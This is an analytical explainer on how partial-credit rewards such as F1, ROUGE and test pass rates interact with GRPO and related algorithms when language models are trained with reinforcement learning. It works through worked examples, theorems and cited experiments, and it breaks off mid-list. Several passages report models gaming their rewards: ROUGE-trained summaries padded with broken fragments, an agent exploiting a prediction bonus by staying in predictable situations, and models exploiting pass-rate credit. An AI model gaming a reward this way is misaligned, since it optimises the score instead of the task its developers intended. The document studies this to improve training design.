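Researchers encountered the problem in summarisation before language models became search agents. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) presents a system trained on news articles, using the F1 form of ROUGE-L, the order-sensitive overlap score, as the reward. The paper compares three versions of the system. One was trained only to predict the words of human summaries, one only on the reward, and one on both. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary on scales from 1 to 10.

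| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-trained summaries had the highest ROUGE-L and the lowest ratings on both scales. Their most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the start of a Grand Prix, trails off into "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It also describes Button finishing ahead of Nico Rosberg in a race he never started. The human summary contains most of the words in that claim, but Lewis Hamilton was the driver who finished ahead of Rosberg. On ROUGE-1, which counts single words in any order, the reward-trained summary scored 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the word-prediction system's summary.

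Such fragments are close to what the rule for adding words predicts. Average scores were around 0.4, so adding a word raised the expected score if it had roughly a one-in-five chance of matching, whether or not it belonged to a sentence. When the reward was instead ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length. Combining the original reward with word prediction scored about two points lower on ROUGE-L than the reward alone, but raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from either method alone.

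## How a wrong answer gets a positive advantage

Training reinforces an answer only if its reward is above the baseline. In GRPO, the baseline is the group's mean reward, so whether a wrong answer with partial credit is reinforced depends on the other rollouts' rewards.

Like PPO, GRPO clips updates that would move a probability too far in one round. *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that clipping can cut a rollout's contribution to zero but cannot reverse its sign. The paper concludes that the sign of the advantage alone determines whether the rollout becomes more probable. This holds for each rollout's own contribution, which the updates from similar rollouts can outweigh because all rollouts change the same parameters.

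### Four wrong dates

Suppose the question is again when Albert Einstein was born, with the gold answer "14 March 1879". GRPO samples four rollouts, and all four are wrong. Their F1 scores are 0.67, 0.40, 0 and 0, which gives:

mean = (0.67 + 0.40 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.27

standard deviation = √[(0.40² + 0.13² + 0.27² + 0.27²) / 4] = 0.28

| Answer | F1 | F1 minus mean | Advantage under F1 | Advantage under exact match |
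|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 1879 | 0.67 | +0.40 | +1.41 | 0 |
| March 1880 | 0.40 | +0.13 | +0.47 | 0 |
| 1955 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 1921 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.94 | 0 |

Exact match leaves the model unchanged, while F1 makes two wrong dates more probable. The advantage applies to every token in a rollout, so the update reinforces the wrong "15" as strongly as the correct "March 1879". (Some implementations divide by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation. This makes every advantage 13% smaller and changes no signs.)

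If the group contains "3/14/1879" instead of "1921", the numbers stay the same, because this answer also has an F1 of 0 even though it is correct. The correct answer gets an advantage of −0.94, while the wrong answer "15 March 1879" gets +1.41. Exact match also scores the correct answer 0, but training on it leaves that answer's probability unchanged, whereas training on F1 lowers it.

The correct answer gets the strongest reinforcement when it matches the gold wording. With "14 March 1879" in place of "1921", the scores are 1, 0.67, 0.40 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.32, +0.41, −0.32 and −1.41. The wrong answer "15 March 1879" still gets a positive advantage.

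A near miss stops gaining once correct answers are common enough. Suppose a group contains n₁ answers that score 1, n₀ that score 0, and any number of near misses that all score s. Comparing s with the group mean and simplifying, a near miss has a positive advantage exactly when:

s > n₁ / (n₁ + n₀)

The number of near misses doesn't affect whether they get a positive advantage. An answer that scores 0.67 gets one as long as the group has fewer than two correct answers for every zero. For a ten-word answer with one wrong word, which scores 0.9, the limit is nine correct answers for every zero. Long near misses are therefore reinforced until the model has almost stopped giving answers that score zero. If a group has no zeros and at least one fully correct answer, every near miss gets a negative advantage.

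### Why an all-wrong group cannot avoid it

*HPO* (2026) explains that under a binary reward, a rollout has a positive advantage only if it succeeds and at least one other rollout in the group fails. A wrong answer can directly receive a positive advantage only if the checker marks it correct.

Graded scores remove that protection. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, because they are deviations from the group mean. If the scores in an all-wrong group differ at all, at least one wrong answer must therefore get a positive advantage and be reinforced. If the scores are all equal, the group provides no training signal.

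The update then depends on whatever does vary between the rollouts. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), correctness and response format each made up half the reward, and rollouts were in groups of five. In runs that replaced the image with a gray canvas, the model was rarely right. At the first step, 61–64% of the groups on one set of prompts and 45–48% on another still had non-zero advantages, because format varied even where correctness did not. By step 30 the format reward had reached at least 0.999, while the mean accuracy reward over steps 19 to 30 was no higher than 0.041.

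Learning the format did no harm there, and the updates nearly stopped once every response had the right format. Under F1, wrong answers differ in how many words they share with the correct answer, and "15 March 1879" can share more words than another wrong answer without being any more correct.

### Constants and multipliers cancel

A designer who wants to discourage wrong answers might subtract something from their rewards, or make partial credit very small. Under GRPO, neither change has any effect in an all-wrong group. Let every reward in a group change from r to ar + b, where a is positive. The mean becomes a × mean + b, and the standard deviation becomes a × standard deviation, because adding a constant does not change the spread. So:

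new advantage = (ar + b − a × mean − b) / (a × standard deviation) = (r − mean) / standard deviation

This is the old advantage. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives the same short proof.

Setting a = 1 shows that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages. If the designer subtracts 1 from every F1 score, "15 March 1879" gets a reward of −0.33, which looks like a punishment, but its advantage is still +1.41.

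Making partial credit smaller does not shrink the advantages. With b = 0 and a = 0.1, the four wrong dates earn 0.067, 0.040, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are also ten times smaller, so the advantages are again +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. *ViRA* (2026) notes that whenever the rewards in a group are not all equal, the squares of its advantages average exactly 1. By this measure, a group of wrong answers with tiny differences in reward pushes the model as hard as a group with both right and wrong answers.

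Shrinking partial credit helps when a group contains a fully correct answer, but it makes no difference on prompts that the model never solves. If the designer multiplies only the partial scores by 0.1 and leaves 1 for a full match, the group with "14 March 1879" has rewards of 1, 0.067, 0.040 and 0, and advantages of about +1.73, −0.50, −0.57 and −0.66. "15 March 1879" now has a negative advantage, whereas under ordinary F1 it would have had a positive one.

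The most extreme case is a group in which only one answer shares any word with the gold answer. In a group of four, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73 whether its score is 0.67 or 0.01, the same as a lone correct answer gets under a binary reward. *ViRA* works out the reverse case, in which one rollout scores below the rest by any amount. In a group of twelve, that rollout's advantage is −3.32, compared with −1 for a wrong answer in a group that is half right.

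Programs add a small number, typically 0.0001 or less, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is slightly inexact. The rewards for the four dates, scaled by 0.1, have a standard deviation of 0.028, which is about 280 times larger than 0.0001.

### Evidence that small rewards stay strong

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of a multiplier directly, in a different kind of task. The models carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulator, in groups of four attempts. Success earned 10 points, and a second reward for predicting the next observation could add at most 0.1 over an episode. The 4-billion-parameter model finished 49.5% of tasks when trained without the prediction reward. When trained with it, the model learned to stay in situations that were easy to predict and finished 1.0%.

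Success ended at 1% or lower whether the multiplier on the prediction reward was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01, and the largest advantages in failed groups stayed between about 7 and 9 with no trend. These advantages could exceed the limit for a group of four because the program standardised over every step of every attempt, up to 200 values. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to 51.6%.

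The cancellation holds only if the small reward accounts for most of the differences within a group, as it did when every attempt failed. Amplification was also only part of the cause of the collapse, since a random reward with the same variance, which the model could not exploit, reduced success to 23.4% without causing a collapse. F1 is more closely tied to the task than a prediction bonus because the gold answer earns the highest score. Although the experiment is good evidence for the algebra, it is therefore weaker evidence of how badly F1 training would go.

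Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found a milder outcome. They trained models to recommend titles in reply to Reddit requests, and one version of the reward was the share of human responders who had named the title. If only one list in a group includes a title that one of 40 people named, GRPO gives that list the same advantage as if all 40 had named the title. Li and colleagues call this fortyfold amplification a worst case. Binary rewards do not have this problem, because in groups of eight their standard deviation varies by a factor of only 1.51. One run with the fractional reward and no length control diverged. With length control, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on the fractional reward did about as well as one trained on a binary reward.

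The division seems to do more harm when small differences in reward are less reliable. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing it improved quality and variety when the reward was dense and noisy, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. F1 has no random noise, since the same answer always gets the same score. But when every answer in a group is wrong, any differences in F1 are errors in measuring correctness, and the division enlarges them.

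### The same group under other algorithms

The choice of algorithm changes the size of these effects more than their direction. The table applies several algorithms to the four wrong dates and assumes, for illustration, that PPO's prediction is 0.50.

| Method | Baseline | 15 March 1879 | March 1880 | 1955 or 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 0 | +0.67 | +0.40 | 0 |
| RLOO | mean of the other three | +0.53 | +0.18 | −0.36 |
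| PPO | predicted reward, here 0.50 | +0.17 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.27 | +0.40 | +0.13 | −0.27 |
| GRPO | 0.27 | +1.41 | +0.47 | −0.94 |

Without a baseline, REINFORCE pushes up every sampled answer that shares a word with the gold answer. Here a constant does matter for individual updates. Subtracting 1 from each score would push all four answers down. Averaged over many samples, though, the constant cancels, and the threshold is the same as before. For a policy that keeps one adjustable score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, the average update to an answer's score is:

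π(y) × (r(y) − expected reward)

So even without a baseline, an answer tends to gain probability only if it beats the policy's average. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO (without the division) as methods that pursue the same objective with different baselines.

RLOO and GRPO without the division are nearly the same method. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for a group of G rollouts:

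r − group mean = (G − 1)/G × (r − mean of the others)

RLOO's advantages always have the same sign as those computed by subtracting the group's mean reward, and in a group of four they are a third larger. This holds for any rewards, including F1.

PPO is the only method in the table that can give every answer in a group a negative advantage because all of them were poor. If its value network predicted a reward of 0.70 for this question, all four dates would get a negative advantage. But the network learns to predict the reward the policy earns, so an accurate prediction is low on a question the model usually gets wrong. Once the prediction falls to about 0.27, the advantages have the same signs as in GRPO, so wrong answers to hard questions can still get a positive advantage even when the value network is accurate.

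In methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation, cutting partial credit to a tenth also cuts an all-wrong group's update to a tenth, while groups with fully correct answers keep most of theirs. Some methods divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, and *ViRA* shows that this preserves differences in scale between groups.

Dropping the division causes its own problem when a reward has several parts. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call tools reached 29.3% average accuracy without the division and 30.2% with it. But the model trained without it never produced the correct format, while the one trained with ordinary GRPO did so 76% of the time.

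### How often failures gain

The calculations show that wrong answers can get a positive advantage, but not how often they do. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a representative batch from early GRPO training, 18% of all rollouts were failures with a positive advantage.

Garg and colleagues used a reward other than F1 to train Qwen3-8B to judge two candidate solutions to a coding or mathematics problem. The model rated each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward was 1 if it rated the correct solution much higher than the other, 0.5 if slightly higher, −1 if equal or slightly lower, and −2 if much lower. Any negative reward counted as a failure, since the model had not preferred the correct solution.

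In one example they print, the model preferred the wrong solution and received −1. The group's mean was −1.125, so its advantage before division by the standard deviation was +0.125. They normally used groups of eight, and seven rewards of −1 with one of −2 would give this mean. In such a group, GRPO reinforces the seven wrong judgements that received −1 because the eighth received −2. As the shift calculation predicts, the negative rewards did not prevent a wrong answer from getting a positive advantage.

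The 18% figure comes from one batch and would be different under F1. The reward used in that batch has only two levels of failure, while F1 has many, so under F1 one wrong answer has more chances to outscore another. But many wrong answers to short questions share no words with the gold answer and tie at zero. The figure still shows that such updates are common enough to matter in a real training run with graded rewards.

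Some wrong answers get a positive advantage by chance. The mean of a few rollouts is often below the policy's true average for the prompt, so an answer that scores below the true average can still get a positive advantage. "March 1880" gets +0.47 in the group of four dates even if the model's answers to that question normally average 0.50. Garg and colleagues estimated the true averages for 80 tasks from 128 rollouts each and then drew groups of eight. The group mean was too low in nearly half of the draws. These errors partly cancel over many groups. When the true average is itself below a wrong answer's score, however, training reinforces that answer systematically. As a remedy, they propose setting a minimum value for the baseline.

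### When a correct output loses

The date "3/14/1879" scores lower than a wrong answer because F1 does not match it to the reference answer. If the reward includes other criteria, a correct output can also score lower than a wrong one even when the scorer marks it as correct. Yan and colleagues prove this for models that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

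Let a correct proof earn α points, and let every proof earn an auxiliary score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as brevity. Call the share of correct proofs in the group p, the average auxiliary score of the correct proofs c, and that of the incorrect ones w. Then:

average reward of correct proofs = α + c

group mean = p(α + c) + (1 − p)w

If the correct proofs average less than the group mean, at least one of them must be below it and have a negative advantage. Subtracting p(α + c) from both sides and dividing by 1 − p reduces the condition to:

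α < w − c

So some correct proof is certain to lose if the incorrect proofs lead on the auxiliary score by more than correctness is worth.

A correct proof can also lose under much milder conditions, although Yan and colleagues argue that it can lose only under this one. For example, if α = 1, two correct proofs with auxiliary scores of 1 and 0 get totals of 2 and 1, and two incorrect proofs with auxiliary scores of 1 each get a total of 1. The mean is 1.25, so the second correct proof is below the mean even though the correct proofs average 1.5.

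A designer who wants the model to prefer short correct proofs to long ones may intend a loss of this kind. The loss is harder to defend when a wrong output gains at the same time, which requires the wrong output to outscore the correct one. The reward in their experiments allowed this, because correctness counted for +1 or −1, while length and repetition could each add or subtract nearly 1. A long, repetitive correct proof could score almost −1, and a short wrong one almost +1. Chawla and colleagues' reward for arithmetic problems has the same defect.

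Adding the two auxiliary scores to a binary reward made proofs shorter but slightly less often correct. The pass rate on the MiniF2F benchmark fell from 84.8% to 83.2%, and the number of problems solved on the harder PutnamBench fell from 27 to 24. The experiment does not separate the effect of reversed signs from the drop in accuracy that normally comes with asking for shorter proofs.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied a length adjustment to stored groups of responses that a reward model had scored for quality. The adjustment reversed the sign of 11.73% of the advantages when the scores were graded, and of 0.30% when they converted the same scores to two values. Graded scores often differ only slightly within a group, so a small adjustment can move a response across the group's mean.

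A response's advantage can change sign even if its own reward is not adjusted, because adjustments to the other responses move the mean. In the group of four dates, suppose every answer except "March 1880" receives an extra 0.20 for formatting. The mean rises from 0.27 to 0.42, and the advantage of "March 1880" changes from positive to negative.

### The case for reinforcing the less wrong answer

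"15 March 1879" is still a better answer than "1955", and a model that learns to prefer it may be moving toward the right date. Without partial credit, a group of entirely wrong answers would produce no update. Shang and colleagues' proof that some reward errors speed up training supports this argument in principle. More directly, Jayadas and colleagues trained a 0.8-billion-parameter search agent with GRPO and found that using F1 as the reward produced better results than using exact match, even when they measured the results by exact match.

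A less wrong answer is a useful step only if the words that earn credit are ones the model still needs to learn. "March 1879" may meet this condition, but the surname in "Mary Washington" does not, because the question already contains it.

Reinforcing the wrong answer "15 March 1879" makes the correct answer, "14 March 1879", more likely only if the gain on "March 1879" also outweighs the loss on "14". The probability of the correct answer is the probability of starting with "14" times the probability of then continuing with "March 1879". Reinforcing the wrong answer lowers the first probability, and it raises the second only if what the model learns after "15" carries over to "14". If the probability of "14" falls from 30% to 25%, the probability of the correct continuation must rise by a fifth, for example from 50% to 60%, just to keep the correct answer as likely as before.

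Finally, the model must keep sampling the correct answer. If reinforcing "15" reduces the chance of the correct answer to 1%, only about 4% of groups of four will contain it. The scorer must also rank the correct answer above the near miss, which F1 does for "14 March 1879" but not for "3/14/1879".

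## When training settles on partly right answers

Training can make the correct answer rarer even when that answer has the highest reward and therefore the largest advantage. In Shang and colleagues' theory of reward errors, how fast an answer's probability grows depends on its current probability as well as its advantage, so a common, partly right answer can come to dominate before a rare correct one has gained much.

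### How a common answer outgrows a better one

Take the simple softmax policy from the previous section, which keeps one adjustable score, called a logit, for each answer. On average over many samples:

growth rate of an answer's logit = its probability × its advantage

An answer's probability matters because training can reinforce the answer only when the model samples it. The advantage here is the reward minus the policy's expected reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

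Suppose the model gives the right answer 1% of the time, a partly right answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, the expected reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.19. With a binary reward it is 0.01.

| Answer | Probability | Advantage, partial credit | Logit growth, partial credit | Advantage, binary | Logit growth, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.01 | +0.81 | +0.0081 | +0.99 | +0.0099 |
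| Partly right | 0.30 | +0.41 | +0.1230 | −0.01 | −0.0030 |
| Wrong | 0.69 | −0.19 | −0.1311 | −0.01 | −0.0069 |

With partial credit, the partly right answer has half the advantage of the right answer, but its logit grows about fifteen times as fast. Only the right answer's logit grows under the binary reward.

The harm takes a while to appear. One step of size 1 raises the right answer from 1% to 1.06% under partial credit and only to 1.02% under the binary reward, because partial credit takes so much probability from the wrong answer. Continuing the calculation, the right answer peaks at about 1.1% and then falls to about 0.25%, while the partly right answer passes 99%. The right answer needs more than 1,000 steps to reach 50%, compared with about 70 under the binary reward. A developer watching the average reward would see quick early progress and then a long plateau near 0.6. (If the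 69% consists of four or more equally likely wrong answers instead of one, the right answer loses probability from the first step.)

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this process self-trapping and trace it to the worst answers. The partly right answer has a positive advantage only while wrong answers keep the expected reward below its reward of 0.6. Once the wrong answers have almost disappeared, that advantage is close to zero, but by then the right answer is so rare that its logit hardly moves. In their example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, ordinary policy gradient needed over 7,000 iterations to escape.

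GRPO's division by the standard deviation should shorten the plateau, because it enlarges updates when rewards barely vary. If a group of eight contains one right answer and seven partly right ones, the right answer gets an advantage of about +2.65. But when each answer has a 0.25% chance of being right, only about 2% of groups of eight contain a right answer.

### The theorem and its conditions

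Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. They compare two training runs that start from the same policy and differ only in the reward for a mediocre output. That reward is between the policy's initial average reward and the maximum in the first run, and is the minimum in the second.

The theorem assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, so every output affects every update without the need for sampling. Each output has a feature vector, which determines how the model's parameters affect its logit. These vectors are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so reinforcing one output does not directly change another's logit. If p is the best output's initial probability, the training time needed to come within a chosen distance of the maximum reward is:

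with credit for the mediocre output: at least a constant × p^(−14/13)

without that credit: at most a constant × p^(−1)

As p shrinks, the lower bound in the first line grows faster than the upper bound in the second, so the difference eventually exceeds any chosen length of time.

The theorem shows that the delay can be arbitrarily long, but it doesn't predict the delay at ordinary probabilities. The exponents in the two bounds differ by only 1/13, so making the right answer a million times rarer increases the ratio between the bounds by a factor of about 2.9. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 and a target within 0.1 of the maximum, the published constants separate the bounds only when p is below about 10^(−69). For those rewards, the theorem also requires p to be below roughly 8 in a million and the wrong outputs to have a combined probability of 3% to 6%, so the policy must already choose the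 mediocre output 94% to 97% of the time.

Simulations give better evidence on that point. Shang and colleagues used five outputs, with a reward of 1 for the best, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the others. The mediocre output began with a probability of 50%, and the best with 5%, 10% or 15%. In each case the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled. The stall lasted longer when the best output began with a lower probability. When the best output began at 5%, the mediocre output's logit initially grew eight times as fast as the best one's. When they changed the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. They saw the same pattern when they trained on sampled outputs instead of exact gradients.

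Training can settle on partly right answers even when the right answer isn't rare at the start. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a single-prompt example in which the policy initially produces an optimal response at least one time in six. Exact-gradient REINFORCE still makes that response exponentially rare, while the expected reward keeps rising. This could not happen with a binary reward, because the expected reward would equal the probability of a right answer.

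Many training programs add a penalty for moving away from the initial model, but Huang and colleagues show that this doesn't prevent the collapse. If the penalty is weak enough for the policy to reach a high reward, it is also weak enough for the probability of the right answer to fall almost to zero during training. Penalizing movement away from a recent version of the policy instead, and updating that version regularly, does help.

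### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on training. A reward error is an output on which the proxy and ground truth rewards disagree. The examples below apply these categories to F1 and exact match, using the question whose gold answer is "14 March 1879".

| Reward error | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output outscores the best one | Harmful: can cause reward hacking | "15 March 1879" earns 0.67 and the correct "3/14/1879" earns 0 |
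| A bad output, more common than the best one, earns more than the average but less than the best | Harmful: can stall training | "15 March 1879" earns 0.67 and the model rarely gives the exact answer |
| An output's incorrect reward is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | "March 1880" earns 0.40 and the average is 0.50 |
| The output is very unlikely | Benign | F1 gives credit to a list of dates that the model almost never writes |
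| A mediocre output, more common than the best one, earns a low reward | Can be beneficial: avoids the stall | Exact match gives "March 1879" zero |

The same theorem covers both the error that stalls training and the one that helps it, with the proxy and ground truth rewards swapped. Whether F1 makes an error on "March 1879" depends on what the designer wants. If the month and year have some value to the user, exact match's reward of zero is an error, but one that may speed up learning of the full date. If only the full date has value, F1's reward of 0.80 is an error that may slow training.

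Reward errors in the benign categories are harmless only under some conditions. An output with a reward below the average usually doesn't gain probability, which is fine for a bad answer but not for a correct one such as "3/14/1879". For unlikely outputs, Shang and colleagues prove that the error has little effect up to a given training time, but the maximum probability they allow for such outputs shrinks exponentially with that time. The guarantee therefore covers only short training or extremely rare outputs.

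Shang and colleagues also tested whether the categories help predict the results of training with learned reward models. The usual measure, ranking accuracy, counts how often a reward model scores the better of two outputs higher. They adjusted it by not counting a mistake when the worse output scored below the policy's average, since such an output should not gain probability. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted improvement better than the standard one, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The categories seem to explain only part of what makes a reward work.

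### Similarity between outputs

In a language model, reinforcing one answer changes the probabilities of others, because all of them depend on the same parameters. Shang and colleagues represent this by dropping the assumption that feature vectors are at right angles. Each output's logit then also changes with the updates to other outputs:

effect of output z on output y's logit = probability of z × advantage of z × similarity of z and y

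Here similarity is the inner product of the two feature vectors, which is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions.

If the mediocre and best outputs have negative similarity, every gain for the mediocre output lowers the best output's logit. The guaranteed delay becomes longer, and for some starting policies the expected reward never exceeds the mediocre output's reward. Training fails in those cases even though some parameter values would give the best output almost all the probability.

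Positive similarity between the mediocre and best outputs can remove the delay. While the mediocre output has a positive advantage, updates that favor it also favor the best output. For one range of vector lengths and similarities, Shang and colleagues prove that training on partial credit takes at most a constant × p^(−1), like training without credit for the mediocre output in the original theorem. Above a certain similarity, partial credit becomes necessary, because giving the mediocre output the minimum reward makes its advantage negative. Updates against it then also work against the best output, and the policy never gets close to the maximum reward.

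The proof for positive similarity requires the best output to have a longer feature vector than the mediocre one, so it does not cover vectors of equal length. However, the paper's simulations showed similar behaviour when all the vectors had length 1.

This result supports the argument for reinforcing a less wrong answer. If learning to write "15 March 1879" also makes the correct "14 March 1879" more likely, penalizing the near miss could do harm. But nobody can tell from the two strings alone whether learning one will make the other more likely.

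### Training on two constraints

Shang and colleagues tested the prediction on language models by asking for responses that met two constraints. They added the same two constraints, taken from the IFBench benchmark, to each of 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of user requests. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes the trade-off in this kind of task between an all-or-nothing reward, which is sparse, and a reward based on the share of constraints met, which is ambiguous.

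The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 96 responses per prompt and no penalty for departing from the initial model. Under one pair of instructions, the model had to begin its response with a verb and start each word with the next letter of the alphabet. At the start of training, it was much more likely to meet the verb constraint. It learned only that constraint with partial credit, but could learn both with the binary reward.

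The other pair of constraints asked for exactly 13 numbers and for each word to be on a new line. The model initially met these two constraints about equally often, and both rewards worked well. Experiments with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same contrast between pairs with unequal and equal initial success rates.

But the binary reward was unreliable. In the main experiment, it taught both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome depended on whether the model produced enough fully correct responses early on, and it varied even with a fixed random seed. If only full compliance is useful, a roughly even chance of learning both constraints is better than reliably learning the verb constraint alone. Someone who can do only one run and gets some value from partial compliance might reasonably prefer the more reliable result.

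Once every response in a GRPO group meets the easier constraint, partial credit gives rewards of 0.5 and 1, while the binary reward gives 0 and 1. Both produce identical advantages after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Partial credit can therefore cause harm only earlier, by reinforcing responses that meet the easier constraint alone until responses that meet the harder one become too rare to sample.

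An appendix reports that unequal starting probabilities don't always cause a stall. For one such pair, which required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list, Qwen3-1.7B learned both constraints under either reward. Another pair combined the verb constraint with an instruction to count from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7. Partial credit taught both of those constraints, but the binary reward did not.

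So partial credit failed when the verb constraint was paired with the alphabet rule and succeeded when it was paired with the counting rule. Similarity between responses might explain the difference, but Shang and colleagues did not measure that similarity. They also selected pairs that showed representative behaviour, so the experiments show that each outcome can occur, but not how common it is.

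Partial credit has also had mixed results in training on code. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports that it sped up early learning but did not improve final performance, and *Agnostics* (2025) reports that models learned to exploit it. Shang and colleagues themselves cite *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) as a case where partial credit helped. The policy in that case almost never wrote a fully correct program, so training began with partial credit and later switched to a binary reward.

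### What carries over to F1

Under F1, a near miss poses the same risk if its reward is above the policy's average and it is more common than the exact gold answer. "Washington" might be such a near miss when the gold answer is "Martha Washington", because the surname is in the question. The model may also rarely produce the gold answer's exact wording, even when it often expresses the same fact in other words.

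But there are often many different near misses under F1, and the growth rule applies to each one separately. Suppose the 30% in the first example were split evenly among ten partly right answers, with a probability of 3% each. Each one's logit would then grow at 0.03 × 0.41 = 0.0123, only about 1.5 times the right answer's rate. A stall is therefore more likely when one near miss is much more probable than the others.

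A language model could still learn the same habit from many different partly right answers. For example, leaving the day out of dates earns partial credit on every question that asks for a full date. The theorem covers a single prompt, so it doesn't describe how such habits spread between prompts.

The effect of similarity is also harder to judge with F1. Any near miss that F1 rewards shares words with the gold answer. Rewarding it may help the model learn those words, but where the two answers differ, giving more probability to the near miss's words leaves less for the gold answer's.

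Shang and colleagues' language-model experiments used constraints and did not test word overlap. Jayadas and colleagues trained a small search agent, which did worst with exact match on all three random seeds. This is evidence against a general rule that partial credit stalls training. However, they compared averages over seven benchmarks, so their result doesn't test the theory, which makes different predictions for different questions.

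A direct test would measure how often the model, before reinforcement learning, gives the exact answer to each training question and how often it gives its most common near miss. It would then train one copy of the model on F1 and another on exact match. If the theory carries over, the F1 copy should do worst on questions where a single near miss is much more common than the exact answer, and the exact-match copy should do worst where the model almost never produced the exact answer before training.

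## Partial credit for programs that pass some tests

Passing unit tests is a firmer basis for partial credit than sharing words with a reference answer, because a program that passes a test has produced the right output for at least one input. The pass rate (the share of tests passed) and the binary reward both give a fully correct program the highest score, so they differ only in how they score wrong programs. The pass rate helps if wrong programs that pass more tests are closer to a correct one.

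### A controlled comparison

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues trained three models with each reward and kept everything else the same. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B are reasoning models, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not. They trained on 3,521 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset and tested on 403 newer ones. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem. They used GRPO for all three models and repeated the comparison with RLOO for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

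The metric is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. The differences in the table are the pass-rate result minus the binary result, in percentage points.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary (%) | Difference | Pass@16, binary (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | +0.3 | 57.6 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | −0.2 | 58.8 | −1.7 |
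| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | −2.2 | 59.1 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | −0.1 | 30.5 | −1.7 |

Three of the four pass@1 differences amount to about one test problem or less. The four pass@16 differences are also small, at seven to nine problems, and the paper reports no repeated runs, but all four favour the binary reward. Pass@16 measures how many problems a model can solve at least once in 16 attempts, so partial credit did not achieve its main purpose of helping models solve more hard problems.

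Partial credit sped up early learning. Under GRPO, the first model improved faster when the reward was the pass rate, but the run with a binary reward later caught up. The early lead was much smaller under RLOO. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages of partly correct programs while fully correct ones are scarce. By the end, the first model's two GRPO runs had produced models with almost the same abilities. Both could solve 2,650 of the training problems, neither could solve 774, and only one of the two could solve another 97.

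Among groups whose scores differed, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. The pass rate was therefore not too coarse, as it would have been if programs tended to pass all the tests or none.

Li, Liu and colleagues also tried two variants on the first model with GRPO. One gave more weight to difficult tests, with difficulty measured by how often programs from three models of varying ability passed them. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512.

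| Reward | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 40.6 | 57.6 |
| Pass rate | 40.9 | 55.6 |
| Difficulty-weighted pass rate | 40.4 | 55.3 |
| Pass rate, then binary | 40.6 | 57.8 |

The early partial credit brought no lasting gain, but it seems to have done no lasting harm, since switching to the binary reward removed the pass@16 deficit. The weighting imitates a scheme Xiaomi used for its MiMo model, but Xiaomi did not publish all the details, so the original might work better.

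### Measuring where an update leads

An update on an all-wrong group is useful if it makes a correct program more likely. Li, Liu and colleagues measured this directly with a gradient probe:

1. They took the model from an early point in pass-rate training and selected problems on which all 16 of its programs were wrong.
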